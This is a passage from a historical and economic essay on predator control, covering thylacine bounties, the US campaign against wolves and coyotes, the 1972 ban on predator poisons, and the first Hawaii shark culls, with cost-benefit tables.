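A thylacine weighed about 17 kilograms, and 45% of that is under 8 kilograms. It was therefore unlikely to kill grown sheep, but a newborn lamb is well within the limit. The skull evidence counts against the scale of the farmers' claims, but it doesn't rule out that thylacines killed some lambs.

### What finished the thylacine

Paddle also argues that disease contributed to the thylacine's decline alongside the bounty. Letters between zoo and museum staff describe thylacines with mange, bleeding skin and hair loss from the late 1890s, and captive animals began to live less than half as long as before. Launceston's zoo obtained 21 thylacines in the eight years to July 1893 and then none for nearly five years. At Woolnorth the kill jumped to 28 in 1900 and 1901 before collapsing. Paddle explains this by an epidemic spreading west across the island, with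 sick animals being easier to catch.

Prowse, Johnson and colleagues tested in *No need for disease* (2013) whether the thylacine's extinction required an epidemic. They first modelled only the thylacines, with the recorded bounty kills and the loss of land to farming. The population usually survived, even with a disease outbreak from 1906 to 1909, unless they assumed heavier hunting, a small starting population or slow breeding. When they added the thylacines' prey, kangaroos and wallabies that settlers shot and that competed with sheep for grass, the simulated thylacines readily died out without any disease.

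This shows that an epidemic was not necessary, though one may still have occurred. The simulated outbreak began in 1906, about a decade later than the one Paddle describes. The model also assumes that thylacines depended on kangaroos and wallabies, which fits poorly with the skull studies, although Prowse and colleagues varied that assumption to allow for smaller prey. On either account, the recorded bounty kills were probably not enough by themselves to cause the extinction. They further reduced a population that was already under strain for reasons the government was not tracking.

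Bounty payments had all but stopped by 1908, which was a warning that the thylacine was in decline. Scientists and other Tasmanians knew that it was becoming rare. Yet a wildlife act of 1928 still listed it as "wholly unprotected", according to the University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon*. The last known capture in the wild was in 1933. Tasmania gave the species full protection on 10 July 1936, 59 days before the last known thylacine died in Hobart's zoo on the night of 7 September.

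Montana could eventually reconsider its campaign because wolves survived in Canada, but thylacines lived only in Tasmania, and by the time the law changed, there was no population left to protect. The risk of permanent loss was a reason to count the sheep thylacines killed before offering a bounty, and to end the bounty when hunters stopped bringing in scalps.

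## The United States campaign against predators, 1905 to 1931

The Bureau of Biological Survey, the US Department of Agriculture agency that took over the killing in 1915, began as a research office. *United States Biological Survey* (Schmidly, Tydeman and Gardner 2016) traces it to 1885, when Congress provided $5,000 to study how birds affected farming. The department put C. Hart Merriam, the zoologist who calculated the cost of Pennsylvania's hawk bounty, in charge. His staff mapped where North American birds and mammals lived and told farmers which species helped or harmed them. An early Biological Survey bulletin on coyotes described both their beneficial and harmful habits, and in it Merriam suggested that fencing might make herding sheep unnecessary.

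Congress pressed the Survey for more practical results. In 1905 the Forest Service, which let ranchers graze stock in the national forests, hired trappers to kill wolves there and asked the Survey to help find the best methods.

### Bailey's report on wolves

The resulting bulletin, *Wolves in Relation to Stock, Game, and the National Forest Reserves* (Bailey, 1907), gave ranchers and forest rangers directions for trapping and poisoning wolves and finding their dens. Vernon Bailey, the Survey's chief field naturalist, took the bulletin's loss figures from ranchers. One manager in New Mexico put his losses to wolves at 10% of his cattle. A speaker at a livestock convention said wolves in central Wyoming took 10% to 20% of each year's increase in the herds. Bailey admitted that the number of cattle killed by wolves "can not be determined", since people rarely found a fresh carcass and a mountain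 lion or a thief might have taken a missing calf. He still thought the reports good enough to draw conclusions from.

From what he saw and heard in New Mexico's Gila forest, Bailey estimated that each of four wolves there killed an animal every three days, or about a hundred cattle a year. At $10 a head, that came to a loss for ranchers of $1,000 a year per wolf. By the 1920s the Survey was using $1,000 as the average yearly damage per wolf across the West.

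Another part of the bulletin casts doubt on that average. Bailey estimated that 40 adult wolves lived in the upper Green River Valley of Wyoming. At a hundred cattle each per year, they would have killed about 1,000 between April and June. The local stockmen's association counted 30 killed in those months of 1905. The count covered only the area around two settlements in the valley, and ranchers must have missed many carcasses, but they would have had to miss a great many to account for so large a difference. Wolves were certainly eating livestock, however many they killed. Bailey examined droppings at about fifty places near another Wyoming settlement, and in nine-tenths of them he found mainly cattle or horse hair.

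Bailey thought bounties had failed. He had heard men boast of leaving wolf pups in their dens to grow up for a higher payment, which is better evidence than Palmer had that hunters exploited the bounties. He also recommended wolf-proof fences around pastures and winter feeding grounds, at 50 to 75 cents a rod (roughly $160 to $240 a mile), but the Survey pursued killing instead.

### How the Survey became a killing agency

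Merriam disliked Washington politics and left in 1910. Mastroni (2012), in *The Conflicted Mission of the United States Bureau of Biological Survey, 1885-1940*, argues that predator control suited Merriam's successor, Henry Henshaw, because it gave a small research bureau something of obvious economic value to offer. Stockmen wanted the federal government to pay for more of the work. They argued that predators from the national forests spread onto private land, and that meat would cost more if the industry alone had to pay for control.

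In 1915 Congress told the Survey to spend at least $125,000 on destroying wolves, coyotes and other animals harmful to farming. When rabies broke out in four western states in 1916, mainly among coyotes, Congress added $75,000. It provided a further $250,000 to protect the food supply after the United States entered the First World War. By 1917 the Survey employed up to 300 hunters and trappers.

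From 1918 the Survey also took money from states, counties and livestock associations, which often raised it through a tax on livestock. In the year to June 1924, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1924), the federal government spent $287,952 on killing predators and $159,715 on rodents. The states, counties and associations added $901,587 for the two programs, about two dollars for every federal dollar.

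Wolves were already scarce when the Survey's hunters began work. In their first year they killed 424 wolves and 11,890 coyotes, or 28 coyotes for each wolf. Over six years they killed 3,630 wolves and 133,604 coyotes, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* (1921). Dunlap points out that only coyotes were numerous enough to justify the appropriations, and the tallies fit his account better than Michael Robinson's. Robinson, a conservation advocate who wrote the chapter on predator control in Schmidly and colleagues, describes the Survey as turning on coyotes once the wolves were nearly gone. The hunters did kill most of the remaining western wolves by the early 1920s, but that was a small part of their work.

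### The mammalogists object

The first organized critics were friends and colleagues of the Survey's staff. Bailey and other Survey biologists had met at his house in 1918 to plan the American Society of Mammalogists, the professional body for scientists who study mammals, and Merriam was its first president. At the society's 1924 meeting, several zoologists, mostly from the West, said the Survey was wiping out local populations, and perhaps whole subspecies, before anyone had studied them. They also objected that its poison was killing valuable fur animals such as skunks and badgers, and that live predators ate the rodents that competed with cattle and sheep for grass.

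E. A. Goldman, a Survey biologist, replied that large predators "no longer have a place in our advancing civilization". He said that wolves would survive in Canada and Mexico, that coyotes were in no danger, and that the Survey was only hastening what ranchers had begun. He was right about coyotes, but Mexico was a poor refuge for wolves because at about this time the Survey started helping American ranchers kill them there too.

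The society appointed Goldman, Bailey and three outside scientists to study the matter. They took four years, largely because they found so little evidence. In 1928 all five agreed that predators had scientific and economic value and that some should survive in national parks and other remote places. The three outsiders, Joseph Dixon, Charles Adams and Edmund Heller, then added a separate report. They accused the livestock industry, the states and the Survey of running an extermination campaign based on false data, and called for predator control suited to each region's needs.

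Paul Redington, who had become head of the Survey in 1927, answered that research on control was unnecessary because predators plainly had to be curbed at once. He also told his staff to stop saying "extermination", a word he had used before Congress the previous year.

### What the Survey knew about losses

The outsiders were right about the data. The loss estimates came from ranchers and state officials, who had strong reasons to make them large. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Freeing the Range Country of Predatory Wild Animals*, a press release from the early 1920s, repeated a claim by the president of New Mexico's agricultural college that predators killed 165,000 sheep a year in that state, but did not explain how he had counted them.

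The Survey's other evidence came from the stomachs of dead predators. W. B. Bell, one of its biologists, presented the results at the 1924 meeting, and the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1924) published them. Of the 36,589 items found in coyote stomachs, 12,478 (34%) were parts of domestic animals, mostly sheep and goats.

That percentage is almost certainly too high. Many of the coyotes had died from eating poisoned bait made of livestock flesh. Government hunters also worked where there was livestock to protect, so coyotes from areas without livestock were probably underrepresented. Even mutton that wasn't bait could have been carrion. Trappers, not scientists, did most of the examinations. In 1930 the zoologist Tracy Storer visited the Survey's food laboratory in Washington and learned that it had examined very few mammal stomachs itself. In the trappers' reports, between a quarter and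 a third of the contents were unidentified.

Even without a correction for bait, Bell's figures also raise a question about the Survey's estimate of the damage bobcats did. Of 3,990 items from bobcats, 2,043 were rodents and 677 were domestic animals. Yet the Survey assumed that a bobcat did $50 of damage a year, the same as a coyote, and gave it no credit for the rodents.

### The mice of Kern County

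The critics' economic case depended on those rodents, and events in Kern County, California, seemed to prove it. The Survey had killed predators there in 1924 and 1925. In January 1927 a horde of mice spread out from a dry lake bed and overran shops and houses. Crushed bodies made roads impassable, and one warehouse yielded two tons of mice.

E. Raymond Hall, a zoologist from the University of California, arrived just after the peak. He accepted that the fields in the lake bed had given the mice plenty of food and cover, but concluded that the main cause was the killing of the animals that ate them. Stanley Piper of the Survey came a week later and blamed the food and cover alone. He pointed out that mouse numbers had risen and crashed long before anyone poisoned coyotes.

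Neither man could settle whether killing predators had increased the number of mice, because conditions in the lake bed were also good for mice and nobody had counted mice in a similar lake bed where the predators were still alive. Dunlap observes that the critics' belief that coyotes kept rodents down was plausible, but they had no data to prove it. Their argument became weaker in the 1930s, when field researchers found that predators often had little effect on the numbers of their prey.

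### The petition and the 1931 Act

By 1929 the Survey was asking for much more money. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Jardine Recommends Appropriation for Predatory Animal Control* (1929) set out a ten-year plan against predators and rodents that would cost the federal government $1,378,700 a year. The department estimated that past control work had saved more than $10 for every dollar spent.

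A. Brazier Howell, an anatomist at Johns Hopkins, organized the opposition. Early in 1930 he sent Redington a petition signed by 148 scientists, which warned that the program endangered all carnivorous mammals, including those that held rodents in check. But the critics had decided to argue on economic grounds alone, and Howell's letter deliberately left out wolves and mountain lions, which he called "truly killers". The decision was understandable, since nobody could show that wolves ate enough rodents to make up for the damage they did. As a result, the petition defended the coyote, which was in little danger, but not the wolf, which had almost disappeared from the West and faced the greatest risk of permanent loss.

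The agriculture committees of both houses began hearings in April 1930. Ranchers and the National Wool Growers Association described heavy losses, and the Survey supported them with figures. Howell and Hall testified against the plan. They could point to hunters who broke the rules and to fur animals killed by mistake, but they could not show that the program lost money. They also offered no alternative, although the Survey had tested fences more than twenty years earlier.

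The two sides also agreed to inspect the poison lines together. According to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Biological Survey Improves Practices in Predator Control* (1931), five Survey biologists and four members of the society found little evidence that poison was killing fur animals in large numbers. The society's committee looked at the same work and condemned it. Olaus Murie, a Survey biologist who investigated separately, saw almost no badger holes or tracks in country that should have been full of animals. He suspected the poison, but his findings did not become public until after Congress had voted.

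Redington's point about private trappers was a better defense than the inspection. He said the Survey employed about 300 men to put out poison under instructions for less than five months a year, while more than 8,000 private trappers were using it with no supervision. If that was even roughly right, stopping the federal hunters would have left most of the poison on the range.

President Hoover signed the Animal Damage Control Act on March 2, 1931. It directed the U.S. Department of Agriculture to conduct campaigns for the "destruction or control" of mountain lions, wolves, coyotes, bobcats, prairie dogs and other harmful animals. The department's *Control of Predatory Animals to Be Aided by 10-Year Program* (1931) reported that Congress had authorized $1 million a year, though none of the increase would be available before July 1932. In May 1931, more than two months after the Act became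 law, Redington announced that the Survey was starting laboratory analysis of coyote stomachs and would open a branch laboratory in the West.

### Was the killing worth its cost?

The Survey published enough figures to apply the test of proportion, which a measure passes if the harm it prevents (e × H) exceeds its cost plus its side-harm (C + S).

The 1929 release put H, the yearly toll of wolves, coyotes, mountain lions and bobcats, at $30 million in livestock and game. Based on the 1924 accounts, C, the cost of killing predators, was roughly $868,000 that year, assuming the states and ranchers divided their money between predators and rodents in the same proportion as the federal government. The Survey never stated e, but the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1922) claimed that a year's killing had saved more than $4 million, or about 13% of $30 million. On the Survey's own figures, the program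 returned over four times its cost and would have failed only if side-harm exceeded $3 million a year.

The $4 million was an estimate, not a measured fall in losses. The Survey probably calculated it by multiplying the number of predators killed by the damage it assumed each would do in a year, based on stockmen's experience. It counted 80,000 predators killed that year, including about 50,000 coyotes that it estimated had died from poison. Its standard assumptions were $1,000 of damage a year for a wolf or mountain lion, $500 for a stock-killing bear and $50 for a coyote or bobcat. Multiplying the kills by those amounts gives $4.9 million.

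If the real losses were a tenth of the claim, or $3 million, and killing still prevented 13% of them, it would have saved $400,000, less than half its cost. The table shows the share of losses that killing had to prevent to break even at different values of H. The $500,000 of side-harm in the last column is only an illustration, because nobody put a price on the dogs and fur animals that died.

| Yearly losses | Share to prevent with no side-harm | Share to prevent with $500,000 of side-harm |
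| --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | 3% | 5% |
| $10 million | 9% | 14% |
| $3 million | 29% | 46% |
| $1 million | 87% | More than all of it |

The result depends most on e, the share of losses that killing prevented. Even if losses were the full $30 million, the program would not be justified if killing prevented less than 3% of them. If losses were only a tenth of that, it would be justified, side-harm aside, if killing prevented a third. The program cost about $11 per dead predator, and the Survey valued a sheep at around $9, so each death had to save little more than one sheep. But many of the dead coyotes may never have attacked a sheep, and others could move into the space they left. Bailey had noticed that ranches that cleared out their wolves soon had more from the neighboring country.

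The Survey had some evidence that killing predators worked. Stockmen told it that losses on many ranges and lambing grounds had become negligible after poisoning. These reports again came from owners who wanted the service to continue, though they would have had little reason to pay for it year after year if they saw no benefit. The national figures do not support their reports. In the early 1920s the Survey put losses before its campaign at $20 million to $30 million a year. In 1929, after its hunters had killed more than a million coyotes, it put current losses at $30 million. The later figure included game, and neither figure was measured, so they cannot prove that the campaign had failed. But if both were right, the killing had at best stopped losses from growing.

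The Survey could have found out by counting dead lambs for a few seasons on ranges with its hunters and on similar ranges without them. Both kinds existed, since Redington said the Survey had to turn down many requests for help because it lacked money. The count would have cost very little compared with $868,000 a year. Much later, *Carnivore-Livestock Conflicts* compared sixty years of sheep numbers with predator control and other factors, and still described the effects on the industry as less well understood than the number of animals removed. APHIS, the department's animal health agency, which runs the program today, cites an analysis of 1998 data that found $3 of livestock saved per dollar spent. That would still pass the test, but it is far below the $10 that the department claimed for predators and rodents together in 1929.

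Critics argued that killing predators increased the damage done by rodents and other small pests, but they could not prove it. The department believed that these pests cost the country hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If killing predators had raised a $200 million annual loss by 2%, the extra $4 million would have cancelled everything the Survey claimed to save.

### Dread or the livestock trade?

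Hostility to predators was widespread in these years. The conservationist William Hornaday, who campaigned to protect songbirds, called the wolf "the acme of cruelty". Survey press releases described coyotes as rogues and rascals, and the 1929 release blamed them for spreading "such dread diseases as rabies and tularemia". Rabies did fit the risk researchers' description of dread, because it was fatal and people could not control it. It led directly to the $75,000 appropriation of 1916.

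But that amount was less than Congress had given to protect livestock the year before, and most of what followed had little to do with danger to people. The coyote, the main target, is small and rarely threatens anyone. The program also drew little public comment in its first years, so it does not fit the pattern of an availability cascade.

The best evidence comes from Colorado, where T. Donald Carter interviewed ranchers for the mammalogists in 1930. Sheep ranchers hated coyotes and supported the poisoning. Every cattle rancher he spoke to about it opposed it, because coyotes seldom took cattle and ate the rodents that ate the grass. Both groups lived in the same country among the same animals, but their opinions depended on what they stood to lose. The cattle ranchers kept quiet in public, partly out of gratitude for the killing of the wolves.

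The livestock trade also paid for most of the work. Feldman (2007), in *Public opinion, the Leopold Report, and the reform of federal predator control*, notes that these direct payments helped create the view that the program was governed more by ranchers' wishes than by objective decisions. The Survey itself stood to benefit from more hunters and a larger budget, and the mammalogists accused it of "drumming up" business. After the Act passed, Merriam, long retired, complained of the livestock industry's "enormous influence in Congress".

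Money therefore explains the campaign better than dread does. Dislike of predators mattered mainly because it left the animals with few defenders. Congressmen saw no reason to keep animals they considered useless, and even the scientists who opposed the poisoning would not speak up for the wolf.

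## How predator poisoning was stopped, 1931 to 1973

The mammalogists who opposed the 1931 Act could not show how coyotes benefited the land, because hardly anyone had measured it. Field researchers began measuring the effects of predators in the 1930s, and their work eventually gave opponents of poisoning a scientific case, though a different one from the case the mammalogists had tried to make.

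### What predators do to their prey

In 1929 Paul Errington began studying how many bobwhite quail survived the winter on different pieces of land. According to Dunlap, three years of records showed that the kind and number of predators made little difference to how many birds were alive in spring. Food and shelter mattered far more. More quail survived on good land than on poor land, regardless of how many had been there in autumn.

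Suppose a farm has enough cover for 50 quail and 80 are living there in October. About 30 will die, and if foxes don't kill them, hawks, hunger or cold will. Shooting the foxes changes how the surplus birds die but not how many survive. Errington warned that he had not explained predation in general, but other researchers got similar results with other small game.

If predators did not reduce the number of quail, there was little point in killing them to help hunters. But by the same reasoning, coyotes might not reduce the number of mice either, and the mammalogists' main economic argument had been that they did.

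Between 1937 and 1941, Adolph Murie studied coyotes in Yellowstone, and wolves and wild Dall sheep in Mount McKinley National Park in Alaska. Earlier researchers had mostly listed what predators ate. Murie also examined the age, sex and health of the prey, and found that wolves and coyotes took mainly the young, the old and the sick, and did not seriously endanger the herds. Dunlap calls this the first scientific justification for letting predators multiply unchecked in national parks. It did not settle how to treat predators on ranches, because a healthy lamb is much easier to catch than a healthy wild sheep.

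### Aldo Leopold and the Kaibab deer

Aldo Leopold, a forester who later helped found the field of game management, at first supported killing predators. In 1920 he called for the extermination of wolves and mountain lions throughout the West, and he led a campaign to rid New Mexico of its last predators.

*National Parks, Science and the 1963 Leopold Report* describes two deer population explosions that helped change Aldo Leopold's mind, one in the 1910s on Arizona's Kaibab Plateau, just north of the Grand Canyon, and another a decade later in the Gila country of New Mexico. He saw that too many deer could ruin the land they lived on, often permanently. A column in High Country News recounts that in 1936 he visited a remote part of Mexico's Sierra Madre, where he found plenty of deer and no coyotes, and wondered whether wolves had kept the coyotes out. He wrote that he had seen only "sick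 land" until then.

Aldo Leopold came to think that people should judge their treatment of land by whether it keeps the whole community of soil, water, plants and animals intact. "You cannot love game and hate predators," he wrote in *Round River* (1953), published after his death. His principle still allowed some killing of predators, and Stowe (1997) argues in *Aldo Leopold's Land Ethic* that it supports controlling predators that threaten rare species.

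The Kaibab became the standard example of what happens without predators. In the usual telling, hunters killed the plateau's predators and the deer multiplied until they had stripped their food supply. The ecologist Graeme Caughley re-examined the evidence in a 1970 paper mainly about Himalayan thar, a goat-like animal, in New Zealand. He seriously doubted that the loss of predators had played a significant part. Wagner (1972), in *Coyotes and Sheep*, explains why the cause is hard to establish. Deer increased across much of North America in the same decades, as cut forests grew back in the East and shrubs spread over grazing land in the West. In most places people had killed the predators while the deer's food supply was also improving, so nobody could separate the two causes, a problem that had also arisen with the mice of Kern County.

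Caughley's criticism weakens the Kaibab case as evidence that predators control deer numbers, but it doesn't refute Leopold, who was also arguing about what people should value.

### Compound 1080

Meanwhile, the killing grew with little public notice. The program moved to the Department of the Interior in 1939. Its hunters killed about 35,000 coyotes a year in the mid-1920s and recorded 111,076 kills in 1942, the highest total ever. Feldman attributes the growth to wartime demand for meat, the influence of western congressmen and the lack of organized opposition.

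In 1947 the program adopted sodium fluoroacetate, known as Compound 1080. It has no color, taste or smell, and 1.6 grams made 100 pounds of horsemeat lethal to coyotes. Poisoned animals went into convulsions. There was no antidote for people. The rules allowed one bait station per 36 square miles, away from roads and water. Agents put the bait out only in winter, to spare hibernating and migrating animals.

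Nobody checked whether predator control saved sheep. Durward Allen, a former head of wildlife research at the Fish and Wildlife Service, told Wagner that in the 1950s he had repeatedly asked for money to evaluate it, and that nobody had seriously considered his requests.

### The Leopold Report

Protests revived around 1960, and in 1963 Interior Secretary Stewart Udall asked five wildlife biologists, chaired by Aldo Leopold's son A. Starker Leopold, to review the program. The Leopold Report of 1964 started from two premises. The first was that all native animals are of value to the public, so government policy should be to look after them. The second was that where a species does significant damage or endangers people, killing some of its members locally is a proper part of management, directed if possible at the animals responsible.

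By that standard, the committee found predator control "considerably in excess of the amount that can be justified". A National Academies memoir of Starker Leopold quotes the committee's advice to limit killing to "cases of proven need". The committee did not want to ban poison. It called 1080 the most efficient method on the western range, and humane when agents used it properly, but it wanted tighter federal regulation because some agents misused it. It also warned that if the program failed to reform itself, the public would sooner or later force harsher changes and might end predator control even where it was needed.

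Udall accepted the report as a guide in 1965. The program became the Division of Wildlife Services under a new head, the biologist Jack Berryman, who replaced 26 of its 33 state supervisors. By 1969 the division had cut its use of 1080 baits by 21% and of strychnine by 22%, and had almost stopped using thallium sulfate, which was probably its least selective poison. Other changes affected only the wording. "Control agents" became "district field assistants", and staff learned to say "toxicant" instead of "poison" and "reduction" instead of "kill", much as Redington had once told staff to stop saying "extermination".

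### How the public turned against poison

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 bestseller about pesticides, had already made many Americans afraid of poisons in the environment. Farley Mowat's *Never Cry Wolf* (1963) made wolves sympathetic, although ecologists disputed its accuracy. In 1969, 40 million people watched an NBC documentary about bounty hunters who shot wolves in Alaska. It showed hunters eating raw wolf flesh, though one hunter said he had been joking for the cameras. The division received more than 1,600 letters of protest, even though the film was not about the division's work. Sheep ranchers asked NBC for airtime to reply, but the network refused.

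In March 1971 the journalist Jack Olsen published a series in *Sports Illustrated* called "The Poisoning of the West", which he expanded into a book later that year. He correctly pointed out that no scientific study had proved the ranchers' claims about losses. He also wrote that mass poisoning could be "a long stride toward the end of life as it is known" in North America, a claim no study supported. In the spring of 1971 a Boy Scout troop found 24 dead eagles near a poisoned bait in Wyoming.

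Compound 1080 had many of the qualities that researchers associate with dread. People could not detect it, there was no treatment, and the government was spreading it on public land. The campaign against it looks more like an availability cascade than any part of the campaign against coyotes does. Each vivid story prepared readers for the next, and the ranchers could not get a reply published in any widely read magazine.

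The eagles, however, were weak evidence against the government's program. In *Political Factors in Animal Damage Control* (1975), Dale Wade notes that officials blamed the misuse of thallium sulfate for the deaths of some 20 eagles. He says government agents had not used it regularly for about 15 years, so a private poisoner was probably responsible. Wade advised livestock producers for the University of California and was sympathetic to them. Feldman writes that the government gave up thallium only in the late 1960s, but by either account it had largely stopped using the poison before the eagles died.

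### The Cain Report and the ban

In mid-1971 the Nixon administration appointed a second committee, under the ecologist Stanley Cain, and gave it about four months. Wagner, who studied coyotes at Utah State University, was one of its seven members. His 1972 lecture comes closer than anything before it to testing whether the killing reduced losses.

He used the number of coyotes killed per man employed as a rough index of the coyote population. For sheep, he used government surveys of deaths from all causes, because ranchers could answer them by counting their animals, without guessing what killed each one. He then compared the 1940s with 1950–70, when 1080 was in general use. The table shows the four northern states where the coyote index fell most, and Texas, where agents used relatively little 1080.

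| State | Change in coyote index after 1080 | Sheep lost to all causes, 1940–49 | Sheep lost to all causes, 1950–70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montana | −69% | 8.4% | 10.3% |
| Wyoming | −52% | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Idaho | −48% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Utah | −48% | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| Texas | −3% | 10.3% | 11.3% |

The poison seems to have reduced coyotes considerably in the north, but sheep deaths did not consistently fall as well. Across nine western states, average losses went from 9.6% to 9.4%. Wagner suggested that the data might be poor, or that predators killed so few sheep that halving those deaths made no visible difference to the total. Coyotes might also have been killing sheep that would have died anyway, as Errington's foxes and hawks did with their prey. However, records based on ranchers' reports of what had killed their sheep showed losses to predators falling by about half in Utah.

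The difference matters for the test of proportion. Utah had about 1.7 million sheep worth roughly $20 each, and predator control there cost about $356,000 a year. If 1080 saved 1% of the sheep, it prevented about $340,000 of losses, and the program roughly broke even. If it saved 3%, it prevented about $1 million, nearly three times the cost. This comparison somewhat understates the program's value, because it counts the cost of every control method but only the benefit of 1080.

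Wagner also found less harm to other animals than the critics had claimed. In most of the northern states, agents accidentally caught more bobcats and other small predators after 1080 arrived, which suggests that these animals had become more common, perhaps because they had fewer coyotes to compete with. He made an exception for rare species, and found it "inconceivable" that anyone had put 1080 within range of the last California condors. He proposed that three or four states stop using poison for five years, with insurance for ranchers and careful research into the results.

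The Cain Report criticized poison more strongly than the Leopold Report had. According to Wade, it called chemicals inhumane and unselective and recommended training landowners to use steel traps, which the earlier committee had considered among the most damaging methods. Cain and Starker Leopold had sat on both committees. Apart from Berryman's reductions, little had changed in the field to explain the reversal, though opinion outside it had changed a great deal.

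On February 8, 1972, as the report came out, President Nixon issued an executive order against poisoning predators on federal land or in federal programs. He said Americans no longer accepted that "the only good predator is a dead one". The order made exceptions for threats to human health or safety, to endangered species and to nationally important natural resources, but not for threats to livestock (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). In March the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled the registration of 1080, strychnine and sodium cyanide for killing predators and prohibited their shipment between states, so the restrictions reached private ranches too. The EPA cited the dead eagles, although thallium was not one of the three poisons.

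Interior Secretary Rogers Morton had promised wool growers and cattlemen a full hearing on the committee's findings, but none took place. Defenders of Wildlife, the Sierra Club and the Humane Society had sued to stop the poisoning. Wade also reproduces an agreement that lawyers filed under seal in late 1971, in which the government said it intended to end the poisoning and would announce the change by February 15, and the groups agreed to wait.

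### What the sheep ranchers lost

Ranchers compared coyotes to muggers, and said that people in cities had the police for protection. They thought the public should judge the program by the money it saved. They also believed they knew the range better than its defenders in New York did.

They were right that averages hid the worst cases. In a survey of Utah ranchers in 1968–69, four out of five lost about 2.5% or less of their sheep to predators, but a few lost several times that. A much better count of losses to coyotes came in 1974, when researchers from the University of Montana followed a flock of about 800 ewes and 1,255 lambs on pasture where nobody controlled coyotes. Veterinarians examined the carcasses and confirmed that predators, nearly all of them coyotes, had killed 354 lambs (28%) and 49 ewes. Losses that large would ruin most sheep farmers. But this was a single flock with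 no protection of any kind, whereas the ban still allowed ranchers to trap and shoot predators.

The government also kept killing coyotes, increasingly from aircraft. The Fish and Wildlife Service reported in a February 1975 letter that its agents had recorded about as many dead coyotes after the ban as before. The true total probably fell, since earlier counts had missed most of the poisoned animals. The Service said its methods controlled livestock losses in most places but did not work well in rough or brushy country.

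The sheep industry was already in trouble before the ban. The number of sheep ranchers fell from 200,000 in 1950 to 59,700 in 1972, while 1080 was in use. Sheep numbers dropped by an average of 5.0% a year in the decade before the ban, then by 5.3% in 1972 and 6.7% in 1973. The ban may have made the decline slightly worse, but the Service pointed out that both figures were within the earlier range. Ranchers clearly lost a cheap method that worked over large areas, and much of their influence over policy.

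Wagner thought the public owed sheep ranchers something in return. If wild animals belong to everyone, he argued, everyone shares responsibility for the damage they do. He estimated that insurance against all sheep deaths in Utah would cost about $2 a head, and suggested that the government could pay part of it.

The government began relaxing the ban in 1973, when the EPA allowed emergency use of the M-44, a device that shoots cyanide into a coyote's mouth. President Ford permitted wider experiments in July 1975, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Coyote Control* (1975) summed up the mood in Washington as "Only Nixon loves a coyote". The EPA approved the M-44 for regular use that September. In April 1976 a White House memo, Cannon's *Predator Control* (1976), presented Ford with the EPA's request to allow limited cyanide use on public land, and Ford amended the order again in May. Reagan revoked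 the order entirely in *Executive Order 12342* (1982), "to permit effective predator control with environmental safeguards", though the EPA still controlled, under separate rules, which poisons anyone could use.

### Public opinion or science?

Feldman argues that public opinion shaped the 1972 ban as much as science did. The timing supports this. The Leopold Report made the scientific case in 1964, but it led to only partial reform over the next seven years. The ban came after the film, the articles and the eagle deaths, and Nixon justified it largely by what Americans valued. The ban also went well beyond the trial that Wagner proposed based on his evidence.

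But Feldman's evidence about public opinion is thin. He cites letters, the size of a television audience and a survey of editorials in five newspapers, which show what editors and activists cared about rather than what most people thought of coyotes. He mentions the lawsuits only in passing, though the sealed agreement suggests that they helped determine when the poisoning stopped. The protesters also relied on scientists. They constantly quoted the Leopold Report, which gave them an authority that the mammalogists of 1930 had lacked.

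The research cast doubt on killing predators over whole regions by any method, while the public objected most strongly to poison. That helps explain why the poisoning stopped but the shooting went on. Fear and hatred of predators had helped support the program, and fear of poison helped end it, though nobody had reliably measured the harm from either. The ban was still easier to defend than the program had been, because nobody had shown that 1080 saved many sheep, and a president could lift the ban if it proved a mistake.

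### The Endangered Species Act

Coyotes had never been at risk of extinction, but wolves were, and Nixon's order did not stop anyone from shooting them. Congress had passed endangered species laws in 1966 and 1969, and on the day of the poison ban Nixon asked for a stronger one. Blakemore notes that it would make killing or capturing an endangered animal a federal offense for the first time. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 355 votes to 4, according to the history blog Open Yesterday's Pages (2024), and Nixon signed it on December 28, 1973. The Nixon Foundation's *40 years ago rn signs endangered species act* (2013) reprints his statement that the law would let the government identify species in danger early and act quickly to save them.

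The Endangered Species Act came late for wolves. In a 1975 letter, the Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that about 750 eastern timber wolves lived in northern Minnesota, with a few more in Wisconsin, and reported a small population of Rocky Mountain wolves in and around Glacier and Yellowstone national parks. The Act reversed the burden of proof. In 1930 critics had to show that killing predators did harm, but now anyone who wanted to kill a listed wolf had to find a legal exception. It later governed the return of wolves to places where federal hunters had wiped them out.

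## Shark culls after fatal attacks, 1959 to 2026

Ranchers lost money to wolves and coyotes, so it is hard to tell how much of the killing came from fear. Sharks take no livestock, and although beach towns may lose visitors after an attack, governments that killed sharks to protect swimmers mostly acted because someone had died and people feared being next. Sharks also fit the description of dread well, since a swimmer usually can't see one coming or do much about it.

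### How many people sharks kill

The International Shark Attack File, a database kept in Florida, counts "unprovoked" bites, meaning bites on a living person who had not first interfered with the shark. *The ISAF 2025 shark attack report*, from the Florida Museum of Natural History, lists 65 confirmed unprovoked bites worldwide in 2025, nine of them fatal. Three more people died in incidents that the museum classed differently. From 2020 to 2024, there were an average of 61 unprovoked bites and eight deaths a year.

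The number of shark bites varies widely from year to year. There were 47 bites and four deaths in 2024, and the Florida Museum of Natural History's *Unprovoked shark bites plummeted in 2024* (2025) called the year exceptionally calm. Australia's record is much worse than its population would suggest. It had 21 bites and five deaths in 2025, while the United States had 25 bites and one death. Three of the five people killed in Australia were surfers bitten by white sharks.

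### The Hawaii culls

On December 13, 1958, a large shark killed 15-year-old Billy Weaver off Lanikai, Oahu. The zoologist Albert Tester concluded from witnesses' accounts that it was probably a tiger shark (*Fatal Shark Attack, Oahu, Hawaii, December 13, 1958*). According to the history site Images of Old Hawaiʻi, a hunt began the next day, with bounties, lines of hooks and pilots searching from the air. It caught three tiger sharks and two sand sharks within days. A control program named after Weaver began in April 1959 and had caught 595 sharks by the end of the year. Only 71 were tiger sharks, the species responsible for most attacks in Hawaii.

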